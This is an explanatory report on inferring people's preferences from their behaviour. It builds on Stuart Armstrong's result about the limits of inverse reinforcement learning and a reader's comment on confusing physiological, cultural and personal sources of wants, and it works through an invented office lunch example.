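# Inferring preferences from behaviour: separating what people want, how wants become actions, and what is observed

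## The argument and where it comes from

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists try it with purchases, and engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) try it with clicks and driving records, but people mostly do it in everyday life without giving it a name. For example, a woman who skips lunch at work may feel unwell, may be keeping a religious fast, or may have skipped lunch for years and hardly notice the hour any more. In each case, the colleague at the next desk sees her stay where she is at one o'clock and eat nothing.

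The explanation changes what the colleague should conclude about her wants and expect her to do next. If she has a bad stomach, she would rather go without food than feel worse, and she will probably eat lunch again once she recovers. If she is fasting, she may be very hungry but ranks the fast above the food, and she will eat when the fast allows it. If she stays at her desk only out of habit, she will be there at one tomorrow too, though an invitation to a good restaurant might persuade her to go out.

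Observers misread people partly because they have a poor idea of how wants turn into actions. According to the argument examined here, they also attribute actions to the wrong origin, such as the body when the action came from religion. The argument comes from a reader's comment on a September 2019 online post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong was defending a mathematical result about the limits of learning preferences from behaviour, and the comment is easiest to understand in that context.

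### Basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". As an evaluation, it differs from a belief about how things are, and it belongs to somebody, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. In this sense a preference is a state of the person, not the choice itself. The woman at her desk may prefer eating to not eating and still go without because she left her purse at home.

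A *source* is what a preference comes from, which can be physiology, culture or the person's individual history. A *preference domain* is the set of preferences that come from one source. The *mapping* is the process that turns preferences, together with beliefs and circumstances, into actions. A forgotten purse is a circumstance, and the mistaken idea that the canteen has closed is a belief. The *range* of a source is the set of actions that its preferences can produce. Skipping lunch is in the range of all three sources, so the colleague can't tell from that alone which source is behind it.

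Computer scientists have their own version of the colleague's task. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and a *reward function* fixes the score for each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that the computer scientists Ng and Russell gave two reasons for wanting such a method when they set out the problem in 2000. It might help to model how people and animals learn, and it could supply a reward function for building an agent that behaves well in a particular field. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour far more concisely than a *policy*, a full list of what the agent does in every situation. For example, someone who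 knows that the woman is fasting can predict that she will refuse a biscuit at four o'clock and chocolate at five without a separate entry for each.

Many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have usually dealt with this problem by assuming a specific, known model of how rewards lead to behaviour and then solving for the rewards, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes. The most common assumption is that people do what best satisfies their own preferences, apart from random mistakes. If the assumed model is wrong, the inferred preferences can be badly wrong too.

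### Armstrong's result and the everyday objection

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that when the observer does not know the mapping from wants to actions, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine the person's preferences, and favouring simple explanations does not help. Armstrong explained the problem a week after the post appeared, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The observer has two unknowns, what the person wants and how rational the person is, and needs an assumption about one to infer the other. If the colleague assumes that the woman acts sensibly on her wants, the missed lunch shows that she did not want to eat, but if he assumes that she is absent-minded, it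 may show only that she forgot.

Many people reject this result when they first hear it, and Armstrong admits that he too found it counter-intuitive. His post answers the obvious objection that people seem to routinely do what the theorem rules out. They infer what others want every day, those others often confirm that the inferences are right, and the inferences are good enough to predict what those others will do next.

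Armstrong accepts that they succeed and disputes how. Human beings, he suggests, have something like an *empathy module*, which takes in another person's behaviour and gives an estimate of what that person wants, and a *prediction module*, which uses the estimate to forecast what the person will do. He offers this as a rough picture, not as anatomy. Evolution reuses what it has, so the modules differ little from one person to the next. Let $E_H$ stand for the empathy module of a person H, and $h_K$ for the history of another person K's behaviour in typical circumstances. K can also turn the module inward, on private deliberations that nobody else sees; call that internal history $\check{h}_K$. With J as a second observer, Armstrong's claim is:

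$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

The left-hand part means that two observers of K reach roughly the same view of what K wants. The right-hand part means that their view roughly matches K's own. If two colleagues see the woman turn pale and hold her stomach, both will think that she feels ill, and she will agree. The prediction module evolved alongside the empathy module, so it is unsurprising that its forecasts also tend to be right. None of the three people reached their conclusions from behaviour alone, because each relied on the same empathy and prediction modules to interpret it.

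This weakens the everyday objection without removing it. Agreement between observers is poor evidence of accuracy if they all share one instrument, since a fault in it would bias them all in the same direction. Agreement with K is better evidence, but only for someone who, like Armstrong, has already decided that K's view of K's own wants carries authority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he grants that a person's choices and statements can both misrepresent what the person prefers, and he locates the actual preferences in the person's internal models, the small mental pictures in which people label outcomes as good or bad. His example is someone who wants company at the cinema. The picture contains the film, the person and the friend who may or may not come, and almost nothing else in the world affects it.

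Armstrong openly calls this an assumption. In *Humans interpreting humans*, a post from earlier in 2019, he lists some interpretations of behaviour that nearly everyone would accept. Somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and somebody who is drunk is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. He then adopts the rule that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality. This is a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which cannot be derived from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann had already pointed towards it by arguing that people often agree when they judge one another to be irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions.

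Armstrong says this reply has limits because the modules work well only in typical situations. He expects them to fail on people who have altered their own minds and on AI systems. He uses "typical" broadly, counting the *Star Trek* universe as more typical than seventh-century China because its inhabitants are mostly slight exaggerations of modern people.

The modules are also hard to write down, so programmers cannot simply code them into a machine. In his *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wants to others, before it can infer wants from actions. He thinks somebody will have to build this in deliberately. One reader objected that recognising cats in pictures is just as instinctive and hard to spell out, but general learning methods do it better than anything programmers designed specially for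 cats. Armstrong conceded that such methods might also learn theory of mind, given data on it, but said they would not settle cases in which people have no definite preference to find.

The remaining limit is that the modules vary somewhat between people and between cultures. Armstrong, citing the psychologist Joan Miller, gives the example that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances. Two observers from different cultures could therefore start from different explanations of the same missed lunch.

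He concludes that both sides are right, because nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but people share assumptions that make the inference possible. He thinks the objection is stronger when people interpret each other, but the theorem matters more for anyone programming a powerful AI, because programmers put their own judgements into a system even when they only pick training examples for a clickbait detector.

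The view of preferences behind this argument is disputed. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong holds that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation that observers adopt, not a fact about the world. A reader, Veedrac, replied that anyone who denies that Veedrac prefers a happy life to a life of agony is factually wrong. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature, which people can put numbers on in many arbitrary ways even though some things really are hotter than others. Armstrong responded that a generic outside observer would find no specific set of preferences in humans, and that subjective preferences, which people define through their own empathy and self-reflection, are enough for his purposes.

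### The comment

The commenter on Armstrong's post agrees that nobody can infer preferences very well from behaviour, and suggests that some of the difficulty may come from people confusing several domains and ranges. In mathematics, a function's domain is the set of inputs it takes, and its range is the set of outputs it returns.

The suggestion begins with the inputs, which are a person's wants. Together these form what the commenter calls the preference domain. Some wants are driven by physiology, some by culture and some by individual factors, which range from habits of many years to what the person did yesterday or five hours ago. These categories can overlap, since a very late breakfast, for example, is a recent individual event that also affects wants through physiology.

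The next element is a function that turns preferences into observable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this function the *planner*. If something close to it exists, an observer has some hope of inferring the preferences from the behaviour. This is the usual picture in inverse reinforcement learning.

The commenter also warns that the three kinds of want come from different domains and map to different ranges of actions. The woman's stomach can make her skip lunch, and it can also make her go home early. A religious fast can make her skip lunch and, if it is strict enough, refuse water. Her habit can make her skip lunch, but not go home early or refuse water. The argument also requires these ranges to overlap, though the commenter does not mention this. If only physiology could make her skip lunch, her colleague could not be wrong about the reason.

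On this view, an observer can fail in two ways. The first is a *mapping error*, in which the observer identifies the right source but infers the wrong preference, because of what the commenter calls the fuzziness of the correct function. Suppose the colleague rightly thinks that the woman's stomach is the cause, but concludes that she wants no food at all, when she would gladly eat plain rice and the canteen has only curry today. The second is a *source error*, which is the comment's own contribution. The observer attributes person A's action x to physiology and infers a physiological preference, when x really comes from A's individual history. The commenter expects "a lot of errors" from this, but "maybe not 100% error."

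The commenter does not explain that last qualification, but the example suggests a reason. A colleague who mistakes a fast for a stomach upset will still correctly predict that the woman will turn down a sandwich at two o'clock. The mistake shows later, when she eats a large dinner after sunset or misses lunch again the next day in perfect health. Inferring the wrong source of behaviour can still give correct predictions while circumstances stay the same, but the predictions tend to fail when circumstances change. More observations of the same kind will not help much, because someone who always looks first for a physical cause will make the same mistake about every fasting colleague, and the errors will not average out. This report therefore calls such errors systematic, though the commenter does not use the word.

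Source errors are easier to study than the problem in Armstrong's theorem because the colleague can investigate them without first deciding how rational the woman is. The colleague can look into whether she has a fever, whether today is a fast day in her religion and whether she ate lunch last month, and Veedrac and Armstrong could agree on all the answers. The answers do not prove which source moved her today, since a devout woman can also have a bad stomach, but they can make one explanation much more likely than another.

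The comment is a few informal paragraphs long. Its author disclaims mathematical expertise and is unsure whether "function" is the right word. The comment includes no data, does not show that wants divide neatly into three kinds, and does not quantify the errors it predicts. Any support for it has to come from other people's theorems, experiments and field studies, nearly all of which were done for other purposes.

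The comment ends by asking Armstrong what rate of accuracy would be acceptable, and whether the goal is mathematical certainty or something else. The commenter grants that shared humanity lets people recognise a good deal of meaning in what others do, and that culture affects how well they manage it. Another reader of the post thought that people overrate their skill at this, and gave "He just wants money" as an example of a verdict that can be blatantly wrong. Armstrong agreed that people are worse at it than they think, but pointed out that they still agree with one another far more than random agents would. That low standard may be enough for deciding whether to offer a colleague some soup, where a wrong guess does little harm and she can simply say no. A system that acts on its guesses about millions of people, few of whom ever get the chance to correct it, would need to meet a much higher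 standard.

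## The argument in mathematical form, with a worked example

The commenter was unsure whether "function" was the right word for the step from wants to actions. It is close enough to be useful, and writing the argument with functions makes it easier to see when source errors can happen and how serious they are. The comment contains no equations, so this report adds the formalisation below, and the numbers in the lunch example are invented for illustration.

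### Domains, ranges and preimages

A function assigns exactly one output to each input, and the *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. The range contains only the outputs the function produces, though some mathematicians use the word for the wider set of outputs it is allowed to produce. The commenter's point would fail under that usage, because all three sources lead to human actions and would therefore share a range.

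Let $D_P$, $D_C$ and $D_I$ be the sets of preferences that come from physiology, culture and individual history, and let $A$ be the set of all actions. If beliefs and circumstances stay fixed, each source $s$ has a mapping $f_s: D_s \to A$. Its range is $A_s = f_s(D_s)$, and the preimage of an action $x$ is

$$f_s^{-1}(x) = \{\,p \in D_s : f_s(p) = x\,\}$$

An observer who sees $x$ has to choose a source $s$ and then a preference $p$ from that source's preimage. The observer makes a source error by choosing the wrong $s$, and a mapping error by choosing the right $s$ but the wrong $p$.

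Mathematically, one function would be enough if its domain contained every preference labelled with its source. A source error would then be the choice of a wrong element from one large preimage. Keeping three separate functions is useful in practice because the colleague can investigate the source separately from the preference.

### Three meanings of "fuzzy"

The commenter blames part of the difficulty on the "fuzziness" of the correct function. This could mean that several preferences lead to the same action, that one preference leads to different actions, or that the observer does not know the function.

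When several preferences lead to the same action, the function is *many-to-one*. The sick woman skips a lunch of curry whether she wants plain rice or no food at all. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for mappings from reward functions to policies. They group together reward functions that produce the same policy. An observer with perfect knowledge of the mapping and unlimited data can find the right group, but cannot tell which member is the true reward function. They point out that this is often harmless, because every member of the group may lead to the same decision. A colleague deciding whether to save the woman some curry does not need to know whether she wants rice.

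One preference can also lead to different actions because of *noise*. Someone who wants lunch may miss it when a phone call runs over. A function cannot return eating on Monday and skipping on Tuesday for the same input, so researchers usually let it return probabilities. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a common formula in which the probability of an action $x$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U(x)}$. $U(x)$ is the value the person expects from the action, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\alpha = 0$, all actions are equally likely. If lunch is worth one point more than no lunch, the woman eats on 73% of days at $\alpha = 1$ and on 95% at $\alpha = 3$.

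Repeated observation reduces the error caused by noise. Suppose she wants lunch every day but misses it by accident one day in five. A colleague who judges by a single day will be wrong 20% of the time. If he watches for nine days and goes by what she does on most of them, he will be wrong only about 2% of the time, provided the accidents are independent.

If the observer does not know the function, repetition can make things worse. Skalse and Abate write $f$ for the mapping that the observer assumes and $g$ for the true one. From behaviour produced by the true reward function $R^*$, the observer arrives at some $R_H$ that satisfies

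$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

If the woman keeps forgetting lunch and her colleague assumes that she acts sensibly, nine missed lunches will make him more certain than one would that she does not want to eat. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise may predict this person's smoking well but infer the wrong values.

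A source error resembles this last problem. A colleague who explains a religious fast with $f_P$ uses a function that had no part in the action, even if he knows well how sick people behave.

### Why the ranges must overlap

The argument needs ranges that differ but are not *disjoint* (ranges are disjoint when no two share an action). If they were disjoint, anyone who knew the ranges and described the action carefully could identify its source, so only careless or ignorant observers would make source errors.

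In the lunch example, the ranges are

$$A_P = \{\text{skip lunch, go home early}\}$$

$$A_C = \{\text{skip lunch, refuse water}\}$$

$$A_I = \{\text{skip lunch}\}$$

The three sets are different and share only one action, skipping lunch. In this simplified office, we can tell that someone who goes home early is ill and that someone who refuses water is fasting, but we can't infer the reason from a skipped lunch alone.

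The overlap between the ranges also depends on how finely the observer describes the action. The description "skipped lunch" fits both a woman who turns pale at the smell of food and a woman who looks up the time of sunset. A colleague across the desk may notice the difference, but someone who has only the canteen's sales records can see only that neither bought anything. Source errors should therefore be more common among observers who work from less detailed records, even when they observe the same people.

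### What source errors cost

Let $q$ be the probability that an observer names the right source. Let $a$ be the probability of inferring the right preference when the source is right, and $b$ the probability of inferring it when the source is wrong. The observer's overall accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose physiology accounts for 50% of the missed lunches in an office, culture for 30% and individual history for 20%, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$. $b$ is above zero because, as the commenter conceded, a wrong source can still lead to a right answer.

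| Observer | $q$ | Wrong preference, wrong source: $(1-q)(1-b)$ | Wrong preference, right source: $q(1-a)$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes physiology | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Names the right source 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Always names the right source | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An observer who always assumes physiology infers the wrong preference after a source error in 40% of cases. Perfect sorting would save only 30%, however, because he would have misread some of those people even with the right source in mind. Rearranging the formula shows this directly:

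$$\text{accuracy} = a - (1-q)(a-b)$$

The second term is the accuracy lost to source errors. It is large only if observers often name the wrong source and doing so makes their inferences much worse. Suppose observers understood all three sources badly, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$. Perfect sorting would then raise the accuracy of someone who always assumes physiology from 0.25 to just 0.30. The commenter's argument therefore matters most for observers who understand sick people, fasting people and people with odd habits fairly well but mix them up. The formula also assumes the same $a$ and $b$ for every source, which is a simplification. For someone who reads illness well but religion very badly, we would need to calculate accuracy separately for each source and weight it by how common that source is.

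An observer who always assumes physiology does not become more accurate by watching for longer. He will name the wrong source for about 50 of 100 missed lunches, and for about 5,000 of 10,000. Random errors partly cancel because they go in different directions, but he always errs by blaming illness.

Survey researchers call a similar effect the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India between May and September 2021 with figures from the country's vaccination portal. Both surveys overstated how many adults had received a first dose. The larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, against 14% for a more carefully designed survey with a median of 2,700. As with the colleague, a larger sample does not remove the bias, although here the bias came from who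 answered rather than from how someone interpreted what he saw.

### Keeping all three explanations open

The colleague could avoid naming a source at all and give each one a probability. When he sees a new action $x$, Bayes' rule tells him how to revise these probabilities:

$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s)\,P(x \mid s)}{\sum_{r} P(r)\,P(x \mid r)}$$

He multiplies the old probability of each source by the chance that it would produce the action, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one. Suppose the woman skips lunch again the next day.

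| Source | Starting probability | Chance of skipping again | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Habit | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A fast is now the most likely explanation, because most upset stomachs in this office clear up overnight. If she had eaten lunch on the second day, the probability of illness would have risen to 0.82.

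Someone who always assumes physiology in effect starts with a probability of 1 for illness and 0 for the others. Zero times anything is zero, so he will still be certain of illness after a month of missed lunches. A colleague who keeps all three explanations open can learn from the same kind of data. If he guesses a fast when she skips the second lunch and illness when she eats it, he will name the right source 67% of the time. With $a$ and $b$ as before, his accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after one extra day. He can learn this way only because the sources give different chances of a second missed lunch; if all three chances were 0.7, his probabilities would never change.

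Evans and colleagues tested a method of this kind on a simulated person choosing where to eat. In three episodes, the person went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided passing a donut shop. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Their model, which allows for the person wanting the café but giving in when donuts are close, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is too close to half to show that most people reason this way, but it does show that many do not simply count visits.

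### Where the probabilities could come from

The colleague's calculation needs starting probabilities and a chance of skipping for each source, and behaviour alone may not supply them. Suppose an employer already knows that the chance of skipping again is 0.2 for illness, 0.9 for fasting and 0.7 for habit, and finds that 51% of the people who skipped lunch yesterday skipped it again today. A group with 50% ill, 30% fasting and 20% skipping from habit would produce this figure, but so would a group with 38% ill, nobody fasting and 62% skipping from habit. Watching another thousand people in the same way would not show which mix is right.

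*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in problems of this form, an analyst can recover the shares of hidden types from one round of choices only if each type can be paired with a different option that it sometimes chooses. The lunch example has three sources but only two options, eating and skipping, so it fails this condition. If the employer also records who goes home early and who refuses water, illness pairs with going home, fasting with refusing water, and habit with only skipping lunch. The shares can then be recovered even though the ranges overlap, so overlap is a greater obstacle to explaining one person's missed lunch than to estimating how common each source is. The employer still needs to know how often each source leads to each action. Otherwise, if 10% of people go home early, perhaps 20% are ill and half of them leave, or 50% are ill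 and a fifth of them leave.

Several different observations of each person can also supply those frequencies. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) showed that, with three hidden groups, five yes-or-no observations per person are enough to recover each group's share and its probability of a "yes" on every observation, except in rare cases. With four observations, some of the unknowns stay undetermined, even though there are only 14 of them and the data contain 15 independent numbers. This follows from an earlier result, cited by Allman and colleagues, that the model's predictions can vary in only 13 independent ways.

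Their result depends on conditions that might not hold in an office. The analyst must know that there are three groups, and the observations within each group must be independent. Missed lunches on five consecutive days probably wouldn't be independent, because a person who is ill on Tuesday is more likely to be ill on Wednesday. The method also doesn't label the groups, so the employer would have to work out from other evidence that the people who refuse water are the ones who are fasting.

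*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) applies Bayes' rule in this way to the paths of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. A small neural network takes a mouse's path and outputs a probability for each of several possible intentions. The method then revises these probabilities according to how well each intention explains the mouse's move. When the model had three intentions, the researchers could recognise them as seeking water, returning home and exploring. Its score on paths not used in training improved from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three, where closer to zero is better.

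The score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, reaching −0.52 with six, so better prediction does not show that three is the true number. They chose three partly because water visits and home visits were the only two clearly marked events in the task, which left exploration as the third. They also ran a simulation with known preferences, in which an agent heads for a goal but gives up after meeting too many barriers. A method that assumed a single intention recovered the goal-seeking preferences slightly better than theirs (an error of 2.06 against 2.40) but did worse on the preferences behind giving up (6.74 against 5.60).

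The intentions in these experiments are goals, while the commenter's argument is about where wants come from. A mouse that runs towards the water may be thirsty, or it may have learned the route over several hours and be following it out of habit. It would count as seeking water in either case, so telling the two apart would take other evidence, such as whether the mouse still runs there after drinking its fill.

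## Whether physiology, culture and personal history are separate sources

Asking whether a mouse runs to water from thirst or from habit makes sense only if thirst and habit are separate. The commenter's argument likewise depends on physiology, culture and individual history being separate. Each produces preferences in a recognisable way, but they constantly affect one another, which limits what "the right source" can mean.

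### How the body produces a preference

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give an exact account of bodily wants. They describe the body by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a *set point*, the ideal level that the body tries to maintain. *Drive* measures how far the body is from its set points:

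$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The numbers $m$ and $n$ control how steeply drive grows with distance, and the theory fits known behaviour best when $n > m > 1$. If an outcome changes the body's state by $K$, its reward is the fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and a canteen lunch adds 4 units. With the invented values $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, drive is the square of the distance from the set point.

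| Energy before lunch | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (very hungry) | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 8 (slightly hungry) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 (full) | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same lunch is attractive to a hungry woman and unpleasant to a full one, because it pushes the full woman past her set point. Other needs also affect the reward from lunch, which drops from 32 to about 15 if the very hungry woman is also 6 units short of water. A colleague could therefore be right that she missed lunch for a physiological reason but wrong about her preference, by blaming a bad stomach when she was mainly thirsty.

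Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that values early rewards above late ones collects the most reward by keeping its body close to the set points. People don't always do this, so Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, independent of need, for very tasty food. With a bonus of 20, the full woman's reward for eating rises from −16 to 4, so she eats.

The body also has to judge food before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste and smell let it estimate what the food will do. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one. When the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, the animals soon switched to it, and they stopped once they had drunk enough. When it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, they never switched.

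These estimates can be wrong. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, points out that artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The estimates may also come partly from learning, in which case a bodily want already partly reflects the person's history.

### How culture and history produce preferences

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, divide the things people value for their own sake into *innate incentives*, such as food and freedom from pain, and *acquired incentives*, which people learn to value, such as keeping a religious fast. They assume that innate incentives are the same everywhere and that acquired ones differ between cultures.

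One way to acquire an incentive is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something neutral becomes valuable because it has come before something good. In an experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they received sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off the sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that made them ill. When the rats later got a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the rats valued the cue itself, since the rats no longer had a reason to want the sugar water.

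Another way is imitation. Earning plastic discs for correct answers did not improve the performance of children aged three to five on a task until they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and came to want them too.

A cultural preference can also be a means to something else. Rigoli and Lennon give the example of someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut, either because they really like it or because they hope to be admired. The woman at her desk may likewise fast because she values the fast, or because she wants her family's approval. If she moved to a city where nobody would know, she would keep fasting in the first case and probably eat lunch in the second.

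On this account, culture affects a person only through what they experience or see others do, so it works by the same kinds of learning as personal history. The practical difference is how many other people had similar experiences. If the woman's reason is cultural, other members of her congregation are probably missing lunch today too, whereas we would have no reason to expect that if it were just her own habit.

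Individual history can also shape choices without giving anything a stored value. In Srivastava and Schrater's *Learning What to Want* (2015), a person remembers only which options were acceptable in which contexts, and gives more weight to contexts that resemble the present one. Suppose the woman found lunch acceptable on 10% of past workdays and 90% of past outings, and that lunch was equally available on both. If the canteen menu reminds her of workdays with probability 0.9 and of outings with probability 0.1, the chance that lunch seems acceptable is

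$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

A restaurant menu that reverses the two probabilities raises the chance to 0.82. This would explain how someone who skips lunch every working day could accept an invitation without a change in her appetite or beliefs.

### What happens when the sources interact

Physiology, culture and personal history seem to affect one another, as the commenter's example of a late breakfast suggested. If people learn from experience which tastes signal nourishment, the cuisine they grew up with probably affects what their bodies crave.

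Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. This response was physiological, but it depended on each animal's past experience of receiving alcohol after the signal.

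The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the general form of this objection in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), while criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot determine who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

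The lunch example has the same problem. Suppose the amount the woman eats at lunch depends on whether it is a fast day and on how much she ate before dawn. The figures are invented.

| | Small meal before dawn | Large meal before dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 600 g | 200 g |
| Fast day | 0 g | 0 g |

Suppose a woman eats a large meal before dawn on a fast day and then eats no lunch. On an ordinary day, after a small early meal, she would eat 600 g at lunch. If we start from the ordinary day, enlarge the early meal and then add the fast, the meal accounts for 400 g of the difference and the fast for 200 g. If we add the fast first, it accounts for all 600 g and the meal for nothing. Neither order is more correct, so there is no fact about how much of the difference is due to the fast, and so to culture.

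Statisticians usually get round this by studying differences across a population. In the method that Lewontin criticises, they split each person's distance from the average into parts:

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

$Y$ is the person's result and $\mu$ is the population average. $G$ is the average for people with the same genes, $E$ is the average for people in the same environment, $GE$ is what $G$ and $E$ together don't explain, and $e$ is random error. In the lunch example, we can replace genes with fasting and environment with the early meal.

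Suppose everyone in an office responds as the table shows. Half the staff have a large meal before dawn, and half are fasting, with fasting equally common among those who had the meal and those who didn't. Fasting then accounts for 67% of the variance in lunches (the average squared distance from the mean), and the early meal for 17%. If only a tenth of the staff are fasting, fasting accounts for 29% and the early meal for 64%. People respond the same way in both cases, so the shares change only because the proportion of staff fasting does.

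We also cannot use these percentages to predict what an intervention would do. In the first office, giving everyone a small meal before dawn would remove one of the two sources of variation but raise the total variance by half. Lewontin makes the same point about holding people's genes or their environment constant. He argues that we need to know the *norm of reaction*, a table showing the result for every combination of causes, of which the lunch table is a small example.

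Separate shares make sense in the special case where the causes' effects add together. If a fast reduced lunch by 200 g whatever the woman had eaten earlier, its contribution would be 200 g. Lewontin thought that scientists assume this far too readily. He plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae of different genetic types at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the type that survived better at one temperature often did worse at another.

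### What remains of the three sources

Lewontin still thought it was worth finding out, where possible, which of two mutually exclusive causes lies behind a disorder, partly because the treatments may differ. Some missed lunches raise the same kind of question. If the woman is healthy, normally eats at one o'clock and has missed lunch only because today is a fast day, a colleague who blames her stomach is wrong.

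Other missed lunches cannot be attributed to a single source. If a woman is both fasting and ill, either reason alone would be enough for her to skip lunch. The earlier calculations assumed that each missed lunch had exactly one source, so they do not apply to an office where the sources often combine.

In both kinds of case, we can still ask what would change if one source were different. If the fast ended now, the healthy woman would eat and the sick woman would not. If the sick woman recovered but the fast continued, she would still eat nothing. A colleague who gets these predictions wrong has misunderstood the sources, even if the sick woman's missed lunch has no single source. Field studies can test such predictions by finding situations where one source changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

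The same reasoning applies to the woman who skipped lunch after a late breakfast. One colleague may say she skipped it because of what she ate at eleven, and another because she was full. The breakfast made her full, and being full led her to skip lunch, so neither colleague has made a source error. They would disagree only if one of them thought she would have been full even without the breakfast.

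However, the question has to specify a period of time. If she moved abroad and ate a new cuisine, her culture would change at once, but her learned cravings might take months to change. We might treat her body as fixed when predicting her behaviour next week, but we shouldn't for next year.

### Would another division work better?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. Economists should then explain behaviour through differences in prices, incomes and accumulated experience, rather than differences in taste.

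On their account, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music gets more appreciation out of each hour, and so consumes more appreciation, even though their tastes haven't changed. Past heroin use means that it takes more heroin to produce the same euphoria. If users are unwilling to give up much euphoria as the amount needed rises, they take more heroin while enjoying less euphoria.

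They explain habit partly by the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper searches for the best price and then keeps buying from the same seller, whose price slowly becomes worse than what is available elsewhere. If a search costs $C$, the item costs $p$ and the seller's price worsens by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

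If a lunch costs $10, a search takes $5 worth of someone's time, and the price worsens by 1% each time, this gives 10 lunches in a row from the same café. A colleague who sees a man buy all ten might infer that he loves the food, when he may only be avoiding another search.

This approach guards against inferring unusual wants from unusual circumstances. It helps less with the fasting woman. Stigler and Becker could treat her religious upbringing as accumulated experience, but that would only rename culture and history, and her colleague would still have to find out about her upbringing. They admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are.

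A person's motivation can also be divided into parts regardless of where they came from. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018) distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the pull that triggers an action, and *approving*, the judgement that the action fits one's goals or self-image. An addict may want a drug without liking or approving of it. Someone may like and approve of a hobby but rarely feel moved to do it.

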